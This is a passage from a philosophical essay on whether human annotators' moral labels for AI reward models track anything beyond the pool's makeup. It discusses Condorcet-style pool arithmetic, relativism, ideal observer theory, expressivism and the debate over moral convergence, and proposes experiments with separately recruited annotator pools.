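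Suppose annotators from one culture learned things in childhood that guide them well on 80% of questions and mislead them on the other 20%, so that each annotator is right 70% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second. Each annotator is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), as in Condorcet's favourable case. But the majority of a large pool gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. A pool of about a hundred annotators reaches that level, and increasing it to a million doesn't improve it.

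Now suppose there are two more cultures, each as reliable as the first but misled on its own 20% of questions, independently of the others. The first culture makes up 80% of the population, and the other two make up 10% each.

| Very large pool | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| First culture only | 80% |
| All three, in proportion to the population | 80% |
| All three, in equal numbers | 90% |

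In the proportional pool, the largest group always decides the vote, so the pool is wrong whenever that group is misled. In the equal pool, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three groups are misled on the same question. This gives a statistical reason for Coyne's preference for variety over proportions when labels are evidence about facts.

Variety helps here only because the two smaller groups are as reliable as the first and make different mistakes. If people in all three cultures learned the same falsehood from the same films, the equal pool would do no better. A developer can't easily tell which groups make independent mistakes on moral questions, because that again requires knowing the right answers.

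In an earlier paper of the same name (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and the example helps to show why. Within each kind of question, the annotators err independently. But they are right on only 20% of the misleading questions, which violates the requirement that each judge be right more than half the time. Treating all the questions together brings accuracy back to 60%, but then the annotators' errors are no longer independent.

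### If moral judgements are relative

So far the discussion has assumed that there is something for annotators to be right about. The simplest form of subjectivism holds that when you call an answer wrong, you are reporting that you disapprove of it. Two annotators who give opposite labels then don't contradict each other, just as one person who says "I'm hungry" doesn't contradict another who says "I'm not." If this is so, their labels are accurate as long as they are sincere and careful, and a reward model trained on those labels summarises a poll of the annotators' attitudes.

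Gilbert Harman (2015) defends a more demanding relativism in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 article. He compares "wrong" with "big". A dog can be big for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is big without a comparison in mind. Harman argues that an action is likewise wrong only relative to an agreement, which exists when each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Nobody needs to have stated the agreement aloud.

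Harman limits this claim to what he calls inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought not to have done something. These imply that the person had reasons to act otherwise, and Harman thinks such reasons depend on the person's own goals and intentions. He imagines a man who was raised to despise outsiders, works contentedly for a company of assassins, and is about to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say the man ought not to do it, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and an enemy. Harman also leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

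Even if Harman is right, an annotator pool doesn't necessarily have a morality. Crowdworkers in 20 countries who have never met may not share any agreement in his sense, and working for the same developer doesn't create one. If half a pool calls a dog big compared with chihuahuas and the other half calls it small compared with Great Danes, the average label doesn't give the dog's size relative to anything. A relativist would therefore want the developer to say which group's agreement is at issue, and then ask people who share that agreement.

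Annotators can also be mistaken on Harman's view, because members of a group can overlook what their own principles imply or get the facts of a case wrong. The reward model's target is then what the group's agreement requires, and a label is fallible evidence of it.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, objects that Harman's account frees too many people from moral obligations. Powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate with us would have no obligations towards us, and neither would people whose moral beliefs differ radically from ours. Harman accepts something close to this in the case of the assassin, so the dispute depends partly on whether one finds that result tolerable.

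### What ideal judges would prefer

Another group of theories also ties value to people's reactions, but the people are idealized. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how everyone involved would experience them. On this view, the observer's approval makes the thing right rather than just reliably indicating that it is.

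Developers cannot recruit the ideal observers Firth describes. On his view, they could still get closer to how such observers would react by giving annotators the relevant facts, time to think and descriptions of how an answer affected people. But the result would not depend on who is asked only if ideal observers who started from different cultures would react alike. If they wouldn't, the result depends on which observer one idealises.

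In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that something is desirable if everyone would want it after correcting their factual errors and making their desires coherent, and that we have some reason to expect people to converge in this way. He noted that past disputes that once looked hopeless had ended partly through moral argument. Sobel replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith had not adequately justified either the claim that reasons require convergence or the expectation that it would happen.

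Smith now considers his attempt to vindicate morality in that book a failure. He illustrates the difficulty with two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total benefit, while Shcanlon ends up with a theory based on principles that people could agree to. To say which of them reasoned badly, we need to know which premises deserve belief. But we were supposed to learn what to believe from what ideal reasoners converge on, so we can't use the right answer to identify the ideal reasoners. A developer who judges annotators' competence by their moral verdicts relies on the same circular reasoning.

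Smith still defends objective morality, and now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent who can learn about the world and act on desires. If his argument works, those requirements apply to every agent capable of reflection, and we can discover them without annotators.

### Why an expressivist need not follow the pool

Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude instead of describing a moral fact. *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (Blackburn, 2002) describes moralising as a practical activity in which we express attitudes and "put pressure on plans, intentions, conducts". This view can seem to imply that right and wrong would change if people's attitudes changed, so a new annotator pool could make a bad answer good.

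An expressivist can reject that conclusion. Suppose a developer disapproves of a response that mocks a user's weight, and a colleague asks whether the response would be good if a different pool enjoyed it. That is a moral question, so the developer answers it using their current attitudes. They object to the mockery because it hurts the user, and it would hurt just as much whoever labelled it. They can therefore say that the response would still be bad and that the new pool's labels would be misguided.

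On this view, "whatever the pool prefers is right" expresses an attitude of deference to the pool, not a neutral description of how morality works, and an expressivist need not share that attitude. The same developer might happily defer to the town about whether to open its library on Sundays. For an expressivist, deciding which comparisons should depend on the people asked is a moral judgement.

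Blackburn calls his version of expressivism quasi-realism because it starts from attitudes but keeps ordinary talk of moral truth. He thinks this talk is legitimate and that philosophers are mistaken to demand a special kind of fact behind it. One worry is that a second developer who finds the mockery funny can use the same words about the first developer's pool, and expressivism alone doesn't determine which of them to believe. Its defenders can answer that only moral argument could settle that, as is true of most disputes between realists.

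### Could convergence settle the matter?

If separately recruited pools moved towards the same labels after learning the facts and thinking about them, that might suggest they were finding a value that does not depend on who is asked. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this idea for whole societies. Michael Huemer, a moral realist, argues that the worldwide retreat of slavery, torture and conquest is best explained by people gradually discovering moral truths. He adds that if opponents would count divergence against realism, they must count convergence in its favour.

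Hassan replies that people often come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that appeared to move. Their estimates of the movement differed widely when they were alone, but drew together when they had to report them to a group. Power can have a similar effect. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a financial reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and later generations could grow up taking that outlook for granted. Commerce also produces agreement, and people in many countries now wear the same brands of trainers.

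Huemer could answer that conformity in one place doesn't explain why so many societies moved in the same direction. Hassan replies that morals may spread because they suit common human emotions or serve a social function. Norms of equality, for instance, protect the majority from the powerful in any hierarchy.

Hassan goes too far in claiming that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument. As Enoch points out about arguments of this kind, a rival explanation has to be better, not just possible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pools would converge 80% of the time if there were a value they could discover, and 60% of the time if there were none, because of shared influences. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should put the probability that there is such a value at 57% if the pools converge and 33% if they don't. Huemer is therefore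 right that the evidence must be able to point in both directions, but Hassan is right that convergence may count for little.

A better experiment would make convergence unlikely unless the pools had good reasons for it. A developer could recruit pools in different countries through different channels, keep them apart, and have everyone label the same pairs in private. Separate teams would write the background information, because pools that all read one briefing might converge on its author's opinions. If these precautions cut the chance that the pools would converge without a discoverable value from 60% to 20%, seeing them converge would raise the probability that such a value exists from 50% to 80%.

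The developer also needs to check separately whether people are responding to the reasons they read or to persuasive writing. The developer could give half of each pool the best case for one answer and the other half the best case for its rival, then swap the cases. If people end up favouring whichever case they read last, the writing is swaying them. If both halves settle on the same answer after reading both cases, they are more likely to be responding to the reasons.

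Including pairs with more predictable outcomes would also help. Pools should converge on who is president of South Africa once they can look it up, but not on whether short answers are nicer than long ones. If they converged on both, the procedure would probably be producing conformity. Hassan, following Mackie, notes that scientists usually agree in advance on what would settle a dispute, while people in moral disputes often don't. The developer could ask the annotators in each pool beforehand what would change their minds, and check whether the pools give the same answers.

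The annotator studies described earlier did not test anything like this. The German and American raters in Ali and colleagues' study, for example, gave similar ratings, but they came from the same platform and received no further information or time to reconsider.

Even a well-designed test would not separate all the theories. Realists can attribute a failure to converge to self-interest. Relativists can explain convergence by saying that the pools turned out to share an agreement, and expressivists by saying that people with similar emotions formed similar attitudes once they knew the same facts. The test is most informative about the simple explanations on each side, which are that annotators disagree only because they lack information and that their labels only repeat their upbringing.

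Even complete agreement between pools would not satisfy everyone. Smith imagines a world in which everybody wants only as much pleasure as possible to exist. Every pool in that world would give the same labels, but he argues that the agreement would still be arbitrary, because people could have existed who all wanted something else. He concludes that the kind of objectivity he had in mind would require every possible rational being to agree, but annotators can only come from people who exist.
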